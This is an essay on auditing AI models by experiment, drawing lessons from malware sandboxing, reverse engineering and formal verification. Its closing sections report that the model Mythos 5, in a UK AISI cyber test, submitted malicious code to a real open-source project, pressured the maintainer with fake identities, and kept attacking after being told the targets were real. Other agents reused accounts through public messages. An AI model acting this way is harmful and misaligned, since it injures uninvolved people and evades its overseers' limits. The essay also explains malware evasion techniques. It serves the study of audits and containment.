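# Auditing AI models by experiment: what malware analysis and systems biology teach

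## What does it mean to audit a system by experiment, without proof?

Auditing an AI model means investigating what it does, what it might do under untested conditions, and sometimes how its internal computation produces the result. Auditors run experiments in which they give the model inputs and record its outputs, or alter numbers inside it and watch what changes. Nobody has a method for proving mathematically that a large model is free of some harmful behaviour, so an auditor's conclusions rest on evidence and can be wrong.

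Malware analysts and systems biologists have also worked without proof for decades. Malware analysts study programs that people built to do damage and, often, to hide it. Systems biologists study how the parts of a living cell act together, in organisms that nobody designed. Both groups have used experimental methods for longer than AI auditors have, and have more experience of being misled by them. How much of what they learned applies to AI auditing depends on how similar AI models are to malware and living cells.

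### A program, a cell and a model

Malware analysts usually receive a program as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, without the source code and its readable names and comments. They can study the code without running it, which is called static analysis. They can also run the program and record what it does, normally in a sandbox, an isolated and instrumented environment. This is called dynamic analysis. A program may do nothing unusual until a trigger appears, such as a particular date, file or phrase.

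Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. Biologists can read its whole DNA sequence, but they cannot work out what each gene does from the sequence alone, because gene products switch other genes on and off and share functions. One way to find out is to disable a gene permanently, which is called a knockout, and see what the cell can no longer do.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It consists of weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has the model file can read them all. To process an input, the network combines its weights with numbers derived from the text, layer after layer. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and an investigator can record all of them too. But nobody can read these numbers as a programmer reads source code and work out how the model will behave.

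A behavioural audit judges a model by how it responds to inputs, so it needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. A mechanistic audit reads or changes the model's internal computation, so it needs white-box access to weights and activations. Its two main interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation, the counterpart of a gene knockout, removes or replaces some of a component's activations to see what changes. Steering adds a chosen direction (a fixed list of numbers) to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

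Behavioural audits correspond fairly well to dynamic analysis, but mechanistic audits correspond less neatly to static analysis. Inspecting the weights of an idle model is static, but most mechanistic work runs the model and measures or interferes with its computation, which is closer to pausing a program partway through to inspect its memory.

### What anyone can prove about a program

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can reliably distinguish viruses from other programs. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a version of itself.

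Suppose there is a perfect virus detector, D. It accepts any program, always finishes, and returns "true" exactly when that program is a virus. An attacker can write a program, CV, that contains D and runs it on CV's own code. CV infects other programs if D returns "false" and infects nothing if D returns "true". So D is wrong about CV whatever it returns, and no perfect detector can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

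Cohen argued that watching a program's behaviour does not avoid the undecidability of detecting viruses. His example was a compiler, which translates source code into machine code. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, but it does this only when given the right source file. To tell whether a particular run will trigger the viral behaviour, a detector has to judge the input by its appearance, which leads back to the same undecidable problem.

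The result rules out only a single detector that is right about every program, so any particular virus can still be detected. Cohen described a virus that an analyst could catch by looking for 1234567 in the first line of a file, though an attacker could evade this check by changing the line to 123456. He also suggested settling for detectors that raise some false alarms and miss some viruses. Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a problem with no general solution may still have solutions that work well in practice.

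A more basic objection is that undecidability results of this kind assume a computer with unlimited memory and time. In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (2013), Bueno, Compton and colleagues worked out what happens on a limited computer. They studied packers, tools that compress or encrypt a malicious program so that its real code appears only in memory, once the program runs. They defined a program as unpacking if, at some point, the processor executes something outside the program's original instructions or the program overwrites one of those instructions.

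With unlimited resources, the question whether a program ever unpacks is undecidable. With limited memory it becomes decidable, because such a machine has only finitely many configurations. For a program that uses at most $s$ bits of space on an input of size $n$, Bueno and colleagues put the number at no more than

$$2^{s+1} \cdot 2^{s} \cdot 2^{(s+1)2^{s}} \cdot (n+1).$$

The factors in this bound are the numbers of possible contents of the machine's working register, positions in the program, memory states, and amounts of unread input. An analyser can run the program and count its steps. If the program exceeds the bound without unpacking, it must be in a loop and will never unpack on that input, so the analyser moves on to the next input, up to a chosen size. The procedure is correct but impractical, because the bound already has more than 3,000 digits for $s = 10$.

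The question is more realistic with a time limit: is there an input on which the program unpacks within $t$ steps? Bueno and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is quick, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In their proof, they construct a program that contains a logical formula, reads its input as a list of true and false values, and unpacks only if those values make the formula true. To trigger the unpacking, an analyst must find such values, and 100 variables have $2^{100}$ possible combinations. The analyst can therefore see the behaviour in the code and still be unable to find the input that triggers it.

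For this kind of question, the practical obstacle is the amount of computation required, which can be reduced. Engineers who verify computer chips face equally intractable problems. In the early 1980s, their model checkers, programs that search the states a circuit can reach, could handle about 16 one-bit memory elements. Three decades later, they could handle around 5,000. One successful family of checkers achieved part of this improvement by giving up completeness, finding shallow faults quickly but missing deep ones. Bueno and colleagues hoped that antivirus software might one day certify that a program will not unpack for the next six months, though they had no such product. They also left out malware that disguises itself by running on its own interpreter, because they could not find a precise definition of this class.

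Malware authors can deliberately make their code harder to analyse without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda showed how to do this with what they called opaque constants. Machine code is full of fixed numbers, such as the address of the next instruction to jump to. They replaced these with code that always computes the same number, but in a way that a static analyser cannot work out. In the strongest version, the code evaluates a logical formula on values picked at random while the program runs. No values can satisfy the formula, so the result is always 0, but proving this from the code alone requires solving an NP-complete problem. Once the numbers are hidden, the analyser can no longer determine where the program jumps, which data it touches or which system functions it calls.

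Moser and colleagues tried this on three worms that four commercial virus scanners all recognised. After the rewriting, two of the scanners missed all three worms. The other two each missed one and caught the rest with the help of telltale bytes in the data section, which an attacker could easily change. A more advanced research detector, which looked for self-copying and ignored the exact bytes, also missed all three. Three worms is a small sample, and nobody had yet seen the technique in real attacks, but the reasoning behind it does not depend on the sample. That reasoning led Moser and colleagues to conclude that analysts must run the code as well as read it, because most such disguises stop working once the processor executes the instructions.

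Running code can also miss faults, as the same experiment shows. Moser and colleagues could check whether their rewritten programs still worked only by testing them. The rewritten Windows Calculator gave correct answers but crashed when the user divided by zero. Whether testers find a fault like that depends on their coverage, the share of a system's possible behaviour or code that their tests exercise.

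### Why "does not deceive" is not yet a theorem

With language models, the main obstacle is the number of possible inputs, not Cohen's argument. A model's weights are a finite list, and for an input of a given length the network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce the next piece of text. In this respect it is like the time-limited machine of Bueno and colleagues, and in principle one could settle a question about its outputs by trying every input. But if a model reads text in fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{5000}$ different inputs of 1,000 fragments, far too many to try.

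But auditors must first solve a harder problem, which is defining what to search for. Unpacking has a one-line definition, while deception has none that a computer could check against a set of weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues for formal guarantees, discusses the difficulty of specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed mathematical description of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. The paper adds that a rule against lying runs into similar trouble. A lie is roughly a statement that the speaker takes to be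 false and presents as true, so checking for lies means establishing what the model takes to be true, and researchers have at best partial methods for that.

### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that testing alone is not enough for the most capable systems. Testers can miss serious failures. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although evaluators had examined it in detail for several months. Test results also apply to real use only if the test inputs resemble the real ones, and this assumption fails badly if a system can recognise a test and act differently in it. The researchers cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

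Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification under the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to do so. The network can stay opaque because the verifier can check the system's outputs without an explanation of how the network produced them.

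The world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit and lets one account for the uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps still warrants confidence of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This reply seems fair, but the bound can be low even when errors are rare. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it falls to about 37% over a thousand steps. The reply also doesn't supply the specification.

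Another part of their case has become much stronger since 2024. They expected advances in automated reasoning to make formal proofs easier to produce, and this has happened for ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project avoided writing specifications by hand. Many libraries already come with a fuzz harness, a small test program that feeds the library random data. Theorem's software turned 239 of these harnesses into formal statements that the harness never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and an independent proof checker verified them. By comparison, it took about twenty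 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel that was the field's earlier landmark.

A proof establishes only what its theorem states, which may be less than a user assumes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data from a stream. Its test program opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof that the program never crashes is correct. But a user who asks twice for 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream makes the library read 16 bytes past the end of the data. Lim and colleagues think the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents verified a kernel of 6,657 lines with 1.6 million lines of proof. It includes the same caution, that proving one precise statement about the kernel is different from proving it "bug-free".

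The difficulty with language models has always been specifying what to prove. A programmer can formally specify "never crashes", but no one can yet do the same for "never deceives", and making proofs easier to produce won't help until someone can. Formal methods may well secure the software around a model, including the sandbox that confines it, but auditors have to rely on experiment for the model's own conduct.

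### Access, opposition and the right answer

Three differences between programs, cells and models largely determine which experimental methods transfer.

AI auditing, malware analysis and systems biology differ in how much access the investigator has. A language model can be the easiest of the three subjects to study. An auditor with white-box access can copy the model, repeat an input a thousand times, read every activation without disturbing the computation, and undo any change. In biology, many measurements destroy the cell, and no two cells are quite alike. Malware analysts can rerun a file as often as they wish, but the program may depend on commands from a server that somebody else controls. However, auditors from outside the company that built a model often get only black-box access, which gives them less to work with than a biologist who can disable a gene.

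The system under study may also work against the investigation. Malware authors expect their code to be analyzed and write it to defeat analysis. A biologist may draw the wrong conclusion when other genes make up for a disabled one, but cells did not evolve to fool biologists. Language models fall between these cases. Usually nobody has deliberately hidden anything in them, but training can produce a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test. An auditor of such a model faces something close to an opponent, even though nobody planned it.

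Model auditors probably have the hardest time checking their conclusions. An analyst who thinks a program deletes files on a certain date can set the clock to that date and watch. A biologist who thinks yeast needs a certain gene to make a nutrient can put the gene back into a strain that lacks it and see whether the ability returns. An auditor who thinks a model gave a false answer in order to mislead has no equally direct check, because the claim is about why the model produced the answer, and nobody has an independent record of that. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a hidden behaviour that they know and the auditors don't, then scoring the auditors' methods on whether they find it.

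## What do malware analysts learn by running a program in a sandbox?

A sandbox run gives a malware analyst a list of what a program did on one machine, on one occasion. Analysts rely on these lists partly because malware code can be made very hard to read and partly because there are so many files to check. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) cites two antivirus companies that received on average 4,300 and 12,300 new samples (suspect files) a day in 2008. Automatic runs help such companies separate variants of known malware from files that a person should examine. But a run can easily miss important behaviour, and how often this happens depends a good deal on how the analyst sets up the sandbox.

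### From a clean machine to a log

The analyst first needs a computer that the program can damage without consequences, which can be an emulator, a virtual machine or a physical machine. An emulator is software that imitates a processor and memory, and often the rest of a computer too. It carries out the suspect program's instructions one at a time, so the analyst can log every one, but it is slow. A virtual machine also behaves like a separate computer, but it runs ordinary instructions directly on the real processor and intercepts only those that would affect the whole machine. This makes it faster, but logging every instruction is harder. A physical machine has no imitation hardware for malware to detect, but it is harder to deploy and monitor.

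Next, the analyst decides what to record. An ordinary program can open a file or send data only through the operating system, using a fixed set of requests called system calls. A log of these calls, with details such as file names and network addresses, therefore captures nearly everything the program does to its surroundings. The exception is malware that gains the operating system's own privileges, because it can act without making the calls.

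Analysts can record the calls from inside or outside the sandboxed system. From inside, they commonly use hooking, which means overwriting the first instructions of a system function with a jump to their own code. That code records the details of the call and then returns control to the original function. The resulting log is easy to read, but malware can check for the altered function or the monitoring software. A monitor built into the emulator or virtual machine is much harder for malware to detect. But it can read only raw memory and processor registers, and must infer from these which program opened which file, a problem Egele and colleagues call the semantic gap. For example, the hardware does not label running programs, so a monitor may identify one by the value in a register that points to that program's memory tables.

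If the analyst blocks all network traffic, a worm that sends spam cannot find a mail server and never tries to send any. If the analyst allows all traffic, the worm may spam real people. Analysts therefore either simulate common internet services or give the program filtered access to the real internet. Simulation is safer, but a bot (a program that takes orders from a remote operator) will probably stay idle because it receives no orders. After the run, the analyst restores the machine to a saved clean state, because results are comparable only if every sample starts from the same conditions.

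### Four settings

*SoK*, by Alrawi, Wong and colleagues, reviews 84 papers that used sandboxes to run Windows malware. It groups the analyst's choices about how to run the malware into four settings: inputs, environment, duration and number of runs.

Inputs include simulated mouse movements, visits to particular websites and made-up replies from a server. The environment is the state of the machine, including its language, installed software and files. Researchers who wanted to attract the people controlling the malware prepared eight different machines, some of them set up to look as if they belonged to invented owners such as a doctor, a gamer and a bitcoin miner. Runs lasted from 200 milliseconds to seven days, and papers often gave no reason for the length. Most researchers ran each sample once, but some ran it 15 times with different languages, time zones and software to see where its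 behaviour differed. Fewer than 40% of the papers documented these settings at all, although Alrawi and colleagues concluded that the settings were among the choices that mattered most. They found no evidence that emulators, virtual machines or physical machines were better overall.

The researchers then tested how much a better set-up reveals. They took 1,471 samples from eight malware families and worked out what each family should do, using manual analysis and, where it existed, leaked or public source code. They ran every sample for up to two minutes in each of two sandboxes. One was Cuckoo, a popular free sandbox, which they left mostly at its default settings. The other was VMRay, a commercial product that monitors from outside the virtual machine. They made the VMRay machine look like a computer that somebody used by installing 18 programs for email, messaging and file transfer, adding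 280 fake documents, leaving saved passwords and cookies, and running a script that clicked the mouse and pressed keys.

On average, the furnished sandbox revealed the expected file activity in 1.6 times as many samples as the default one. The ratio was 4.5 for network activity, 4.6 for changes to the Windows registry (a database of settings) and 11.3 for mutexes, which are markers that malware often uses to prevent a second copy from starting. The mutex ratio is so high partly because the default sandbox recorded mutexes for only two families. In the Agent Tesla family, 47.5% of samples contacted a malicious address in the furnished sandbox, compared with none in the default one.

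The test shows that an analyst with only the default sandbox would have seen very little from many password-stealing programs. It does not show which changes helped, because the two sandboxes were different products, with different monitoring as well as different contents.

Even in the furnished sandbox, only 26.5% of the samples of a family called Formbook contacted a malicious address, and 70.5% failed to run because of their defences against analysis. In another family, BlackNET, 72% of the samples crashed because components were missing or the samples did not work on Windows 10. Samples that fail in either way leave little activity in the log, and so does a harmless program. More activity is not always better, either. Samples of a family called Neutrino touched more files in the default sandbox, but this was part of their defence against analysis.

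Quiet logs can also mislead automatic tools. Alrawi and colleagues trained classifiers to use a sample's log to identify which of eight families it belonged to. The best classifier was right 96.5% of the time with logs from the furnished sandbox and 70.3% of the time with logs from the default one. The researchers suspected that even the lower score rested partly on missing activity. A classifier can learn to recognise a family by the fact that its samples do nothing in the sandbox, but analysts learn little about the malware from that.

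### Does a longer run help?

If a run reveals too little, analysts can let the program run for longer. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues measured how much more a longer run reveals. They collected 100,000 Windows programs from the scanning service VirusTotal. About 86,000 were malicious and newly submitted, and the rest were harmless programs that had been there for at least six months. They ran each program in an emulator for up to 15 minutes. The emulator recorded the run and replayed it afterwards to take detailed measurements, so that these did not slow down the original run. Each program took about an hour to analyse.

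They counted basic blocks, stretches of machine code that the processor enters only at the start and leaves only at the end. Let $B(t)$ be the set of a program's blocks that have run by time $t$, $T$ the end of the run, and $P$ the set of all blocks in the program. The two measures of coverage are then

$$R(t) = \frac{|B(t)|}{|B(T)|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(t) = \frac{|B(t)|}{|P|}.$$

Relative coverage, $R$, is the code executed so far as a share of the code executed in the whole run, and absolute coverage, $A$, is the same code as a share of all the code in the program, $P$. The absolute figures are less certain because the researchers estimated $P$ by copying the program's memory just before it ended and translating the bytes back into instructions.

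Across all the programs, relative coverage, the share of the code executed during a run that had already executed by a given time, reached 98% within two minutes. Most programs had finished by then, but even those still running after 15 minutes had passed 90% in the first minute. Absolute coverage, the share of a program's code that ran at all, was much lower. It averaged about 22% and was mostly between 10% and 40%.

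In the programs that ran for the full 15 minutes, system calls accumulated at a steady rate, but mostly from code that had already run. Ransomware, for instance, encrypts one file after another with the same instructions. In one sample, the first three minutes captured over 90% of the blocks but only 16% of the system calls.

The later calls did not make malware easier to recognise, either. Küchler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell malicious programs from harmless ones, and scored it by how often it ranked a random malicious program above a random harmless one. It scored 0.968 with the system calls from the first minute and 0.966 with those from the first ten minutes.

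The researchers excluded about a tenth of the programs because they showed too little activity, so the percentages describe only programs that ran properly. Network contacts seem to take longer to observe. Küchler and colleagues cite an experiment by Rossow and colleagues (2011) in which the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the addresses that malware contacted within an hour. The emulator skipped any pauses that a program requested, but adding them back into the timeline hardly changed the coverage curve. Only about 3% of the malicious programs paused for more than three minutes.

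The most important limit of the 98% figure is that it is a share of the code that ran within fifteen minutes, so code that waits for a date next month is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Absolute coverage includes such code in the total, but it doesn't distinguish a hidden attack from an unused menu option. The harmless programs averaged 24% absolute coverage, about the same as the malware, so low coverage is normal and doesn't indicate that a program is hiding something.

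Running a sample for longer may reveal nothing more. Blackmoon, a family of banking trojans, tries to insert its code into certain other programs. None of those programs was running in the sandbox, so the Blackmoon samples quit early, and a longer time limit would not have changed that.

An analyst who wants to see more should usually change the inputs or the environment before extending the run. Küchler and colleagues did not compare the two approaches directly, but the early plateau in their data and the gains from Alrawi's furnished sandbox both suggest this. Companies already keep their runs short. When Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless test program to various security services, 32 sandboxes ran it, each for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Of these, 23 ran it only once, and so in only one environment.

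### Forcing the other branch

Changing the environment by guesswork is slow, because most changes make no difference to a given program. Some triggers are also nearly impossible to guess. The Michelangelo virus delivered its payload only on 6 March, and many bots wait for a command word that the analyst doesn't know. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a tool that identifies which inputs matter by tracking how the program uses them. It works in four steps.

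1. **Label the inputs.** When the program reads the clock, a file, the network or another chosen source, the tool attaches a label to the data. Copies keep the same label. If the program calculates something from labelled data, the result gets a new label and the tool records the equation that connects the two.
2. **Save the state.** When the program reaches a branch that depends on labelled data, the tool saves the program's memory and registers. The program then continues down the branch that the real input selects, and the tool notes the condition that this branch requires.
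3. **Rewind.** When the program tries to exit, crashes or has spent 20 seconds on one path, the tool restores the latest saved state that still has an untried branch.
4. **Force the other branch.** The tool calculates an input that would lead down the untried branch and also satisfies every earlier condition on the path. If the program has already checked that $x > 0$ and the untried branch needs $x < 2$, for whole numbers the only answer is $x = 1$. The tool writes the new value everywhere in memory that depends on the input and lets the program continue. If there is no such value, it gives up on that branch.

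The tool repeats the last three steps until it has no untried branches or runs out of time.

The Blaster worm, for example, contains code for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic, but it checks the date before attacking. The code that Moser and colleagues print launches the attack only if the day is after the 15th and the month is August or later.

Suppose the analyst runs the worm on 1 January. The worm gets the date from Windows, and the tool labels the day $d$ and the month $m$. When the worm checks whether $d > 15$, the tool saves the state. The check fails because $d = 1$, and the worm carries on without attacking. When this path ends, the tool rewinds to the check and changes the day to 16. The worm then checks whether $m \geq 8$, and the tool saves the state again. This check fails because $m = 1$. When this path ends, the tool rewinds to the second check,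 keeps $d > 15$ and changes the month to 8, and the worm launches its attack. The tool reports both the attack and the conditions that led to it.

Finding the attack and its exact dates took three paths. The printed condition holds on 78 days a year, so an analyst who ran the worm on a random day would see the attack about one time in five, and would not learn from that run what had triggered it. For a trigger like Michelangelo's, the chance would be one in 365.

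The date arrives as text, and the worm converts it into a number before comparing it with 15. If the two characters of a day have the codes $a$ and $b$, the number is $10(a - 48) + (b - 48)$. This equation is linear, so the tool can solve it backwards to find the text "16". The tool can force a branch only when the calculations are this simple.

Moser and colleagues tried the tool on 308 samples that an antivirus company had collected. Of these, 229 read at least one of the labelled sources, and 172 had a branch that depended on the data. In 151 of those, the tool reached over 10% more blocks than an ordinary run, and in 43 it reached over 200% more. The largest increase was more than 3,400%, for a worm that ran its payload only if its own file had a particular name.

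Running more of a program's code does not always reveal more malicious behaviour. Many samples check for a mutex and exit if they find it, so forcing that branch reveals only the exit. In other cases, the tool found behaviour that an ordinary run would have missed. The Kriz virus checks for a certain file when it starts. If the file is absent, the virus copies itself into a system folder and stops, so a single run shows an installation but no attack. With a bot called rxBot, the tool supplied random characters in place of network data, then used the program's comparisons to work out which command words the bot accepted and what each one did.

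The main difficulty is the number of paths. If a program makes $n$ independent checks one after another, there can be $2^n$ paths through them. Twenty checks can give about a million paths, which would take eight months to run at 20 seconds each. Moser and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when time ran out. They avoided some of these paths by treating a string comparison as a single branch, where a naive tool would branch at every character. But a malware author can add pointless branches faster than an analyst can remove them. Küchler and colleagues consider such methods too slow for services that process many files.

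A malware author can also make the calculation infeasible to reverse. For instance, a program can put its input through a one-way hash function and compare the result with a stored value. The tool can find the branch but not an input that leads to it, much like the analyst facing the logical formula in Bueno and colleagues' proof. Moser and colleagues suggest that the tool could take the branch anyway, without making the rest of memory consistent with that choice. The tool would then reach more code, but the analyst would not know what input triggers it. The program might also crash or do something that no real input could make it do, so such behaviour is weaker evidence about what the program does in use.

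### How experts decide what to examine

Automatic exploration tries to follow every branch that depends on a labelled input, while human experts are selective. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* is a set of notes by Neel Nanda, who studies the internal computation of neural networks, from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Reverse engineers work out how a program functions from its machine code. Yona explained that they rarely aim to recover the whole source code, which would usually be a waste of time. Beginners tend to get lost tracking every variable. An expert starts with a question, tries the program on many inputs, guesses how it might work, and then looks for an input or a piece of code that would distinguish between the guesses.

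Yona gave an example of such a guess. Suppose a program opens compressed images, and the analyst wants to find the code that decompresses them. Decompression needs many multiplications of fractional numbers, which are rare in other code. If the code that handles image files calls a block full of such multiplications, that block very probably does the decompression, though the call alone would be weak evidence.

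A reverse engineer can also start from visible behaviour. For example, Photoshop shows a pop-up window when a user enters a wrong serial number. The reverse engineer can set a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a program, to pause Photoshop wherever its code creates a pop-up. When they enter a wrong number, the program pauses at the place that creates this pop-up. The list of functions active at that moment leads back to the code that checks the number, so they can ignore the rest of an enormous program.

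These are one expert's views, recorded in someone else's notes, but observational studies describe much the same practice. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 experienced reverse engineers, five of whom analysed malware, redo a recent piece of work and explain their decisions. The engineers worked in three phases. They first got an overview of the program, and 15 of the 16 listed the text and system functions it contained. They then skimmed the parts that looked promising for familiar patterns. Finally, they ran small experiments to test specific guesses, and used what they learned to choose other parts to skim. They mostly read code in the first two phases and ran it in the last, when 13 of them executed the program under chosen conditions to see whether it did what they expected.

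One malware analyst in the study found a list of well-known websites in a bot's code, followed by attempts to connect to each, and concluded from past experience that the bot was checking for an internet connection. Another analyst edited a program that checked for a debugger so that the check always came back negative, which forced a branch by hand. A third suspected that some malware used a published encryption method called Blowfish, so he ran the malware and a public version of Blowfish on a file of zeros to see whether the outputs matched. This was an unusually good test because the public version gave him an independent correct answer to compare against.

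Votipka and colleagues warn that a study of this kind cannot measure how common or effective a practice is, and that someone who did not mention a habit may still have it. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), in *RE-Mind*, measured one part of the work, reading code. They asked 39 novices and 33 experts to solve two exercises on a website that blurred all but one basic block at a time, so the researchers could record what each person looked at and for how long. Experts visited fewer blocks than novices and dismissed 22% of those blocks in under two seconds. Novices returned to the same blocks more often. Participants could not run the programs, and the blurring slowed them down, so the figures may not match ordinary work.

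Experts can skip so much of the code because people wrote it using standard system functions and familiar patterns, and because the experts usually have a definite question to answer. Skipping code is less reliable for ruling out behaviour that nobody suspects. An expert who dismisses a block in two seconds is judging it by what such code usually does, and a malware author can make a trigger look ordinary.

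## How far does testing a model's behaviour resemble running malware in a sandbox?

A behavioural audit, like a sandbox run, puts a system in controlled surroundings and records what it does. In an audit, the surroundings are mostly text. When the language model under test issues a command to open a file, it has to receive the file's contents in reply. In current audits, another language model often writes those contents, as well as the messages from people the tested model interacts with.

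### The parts of an audit

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, which Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Petri* (2025), shows how these tests are usually set up. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore, called a seed. An auditor model turns the seed into a full scenario. It writes instructions for the model under test (the target), invents tools for it, makes up a result each time the target uses one, and plays the user. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for problems such as deception. A second version of Petri, from January 2026, added a check on whether the auditor's messages look realistic.

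Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, starts from a researcher's description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), instead of a situation. Its models identify what would count as an example, generate many scenarios that might produce one, run them and score the transcripts. Bloom then reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour clearly appeared. This makes it better suited than Petri to measuring how common a known problem is, while Petri is more useful for finding unexpected problems.

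Most parts of such an audit have a counterpart in a malware sandbox.

| Behavioural audit | Malware sandbox | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and scenario | Inputs and environment, such as files, language and date | An auditor can change a scenario by rewriting a sentence |
| Simulated tools | Emulated machine and imitation internet services | A language model invents the results, so they can contradict each other |
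| Auditor model | Script that clicks the mouse, made-up server replies | The auditor adapts to what the target does |
| Going back to an earlier turn | Restoring a saved state | Very little; both are exact |
| Transcript | Log of system calls | Much of the transcript needs interpretation |
| Judge | Rules or a classifier that label the log | The judge reads for meaning and can misread |

Developers publish audit results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to an earlier model's, Opus 4.8. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The test and the experiments that followed show which practices from malware sandboxing model auditors can adopt, and what happens when they neglect one.

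### The July 2026 test

To measure how well models can hack, AISI gave each one a simulated computer network and asked it to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs in all, inside virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

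In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, then created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, configuration errors made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

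The behaviour appeared in nine of 43 runs (21%), so a single run would have missed it about four times in five. Repetition matters more for language models than for most malware, because a model normally picks each piece of text partly at random and can act differently from the same starting point.

However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent (a model acting through tools over many steps) left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Restoring a clean machine after each run would not have prevented this, because nobody can restore the public internet to a saved state.

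### Containment

Malware analysts assume that a sample will attack whatever it can reach, so they simulate the internet or filter the traffic. AISI's virtual machines protected AISI, and no agent tried to break out of them, but the outside world had much less protection. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Until then, the last defence had been the caution of the maintainer who refused the code and of a suspicious member of the public who opened it inside a sandbox.

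AISI said it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that several incidents in 2026 had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view, the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

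AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the usual rule for analysing malware, and the case for it is at least as strong for AI models, because an auditor who relies on a model's good behaviour to keep the test safe is assuming the property that the test should measure.

Complete logs let both organisations look for earlier cases. AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a larger search, prompted by separate incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out the transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then scanned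 roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

### Replaying the attack

During the original run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have attacked because it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing only the information the model had.

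They used compaction, a feature of long tasks. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The replays had four steps.

1. **Return to the decision.** The researchers produced a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code.
2. **Edit the summary.** They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications. One stated that the machine was on the live public internet, another that the maintainers fell outside the authorised targets, and another that the attack would affect real people.
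3. **Let the model continue.** Petri simulated the tools for up to 50 turns, with no internet connection.
4. **Ask separately.** From the same starting point, they asked the model directly whether, for example, attacking would harm a real person.

The experiment included 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. A run counted as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

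The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it attacked in three of 25 runs.

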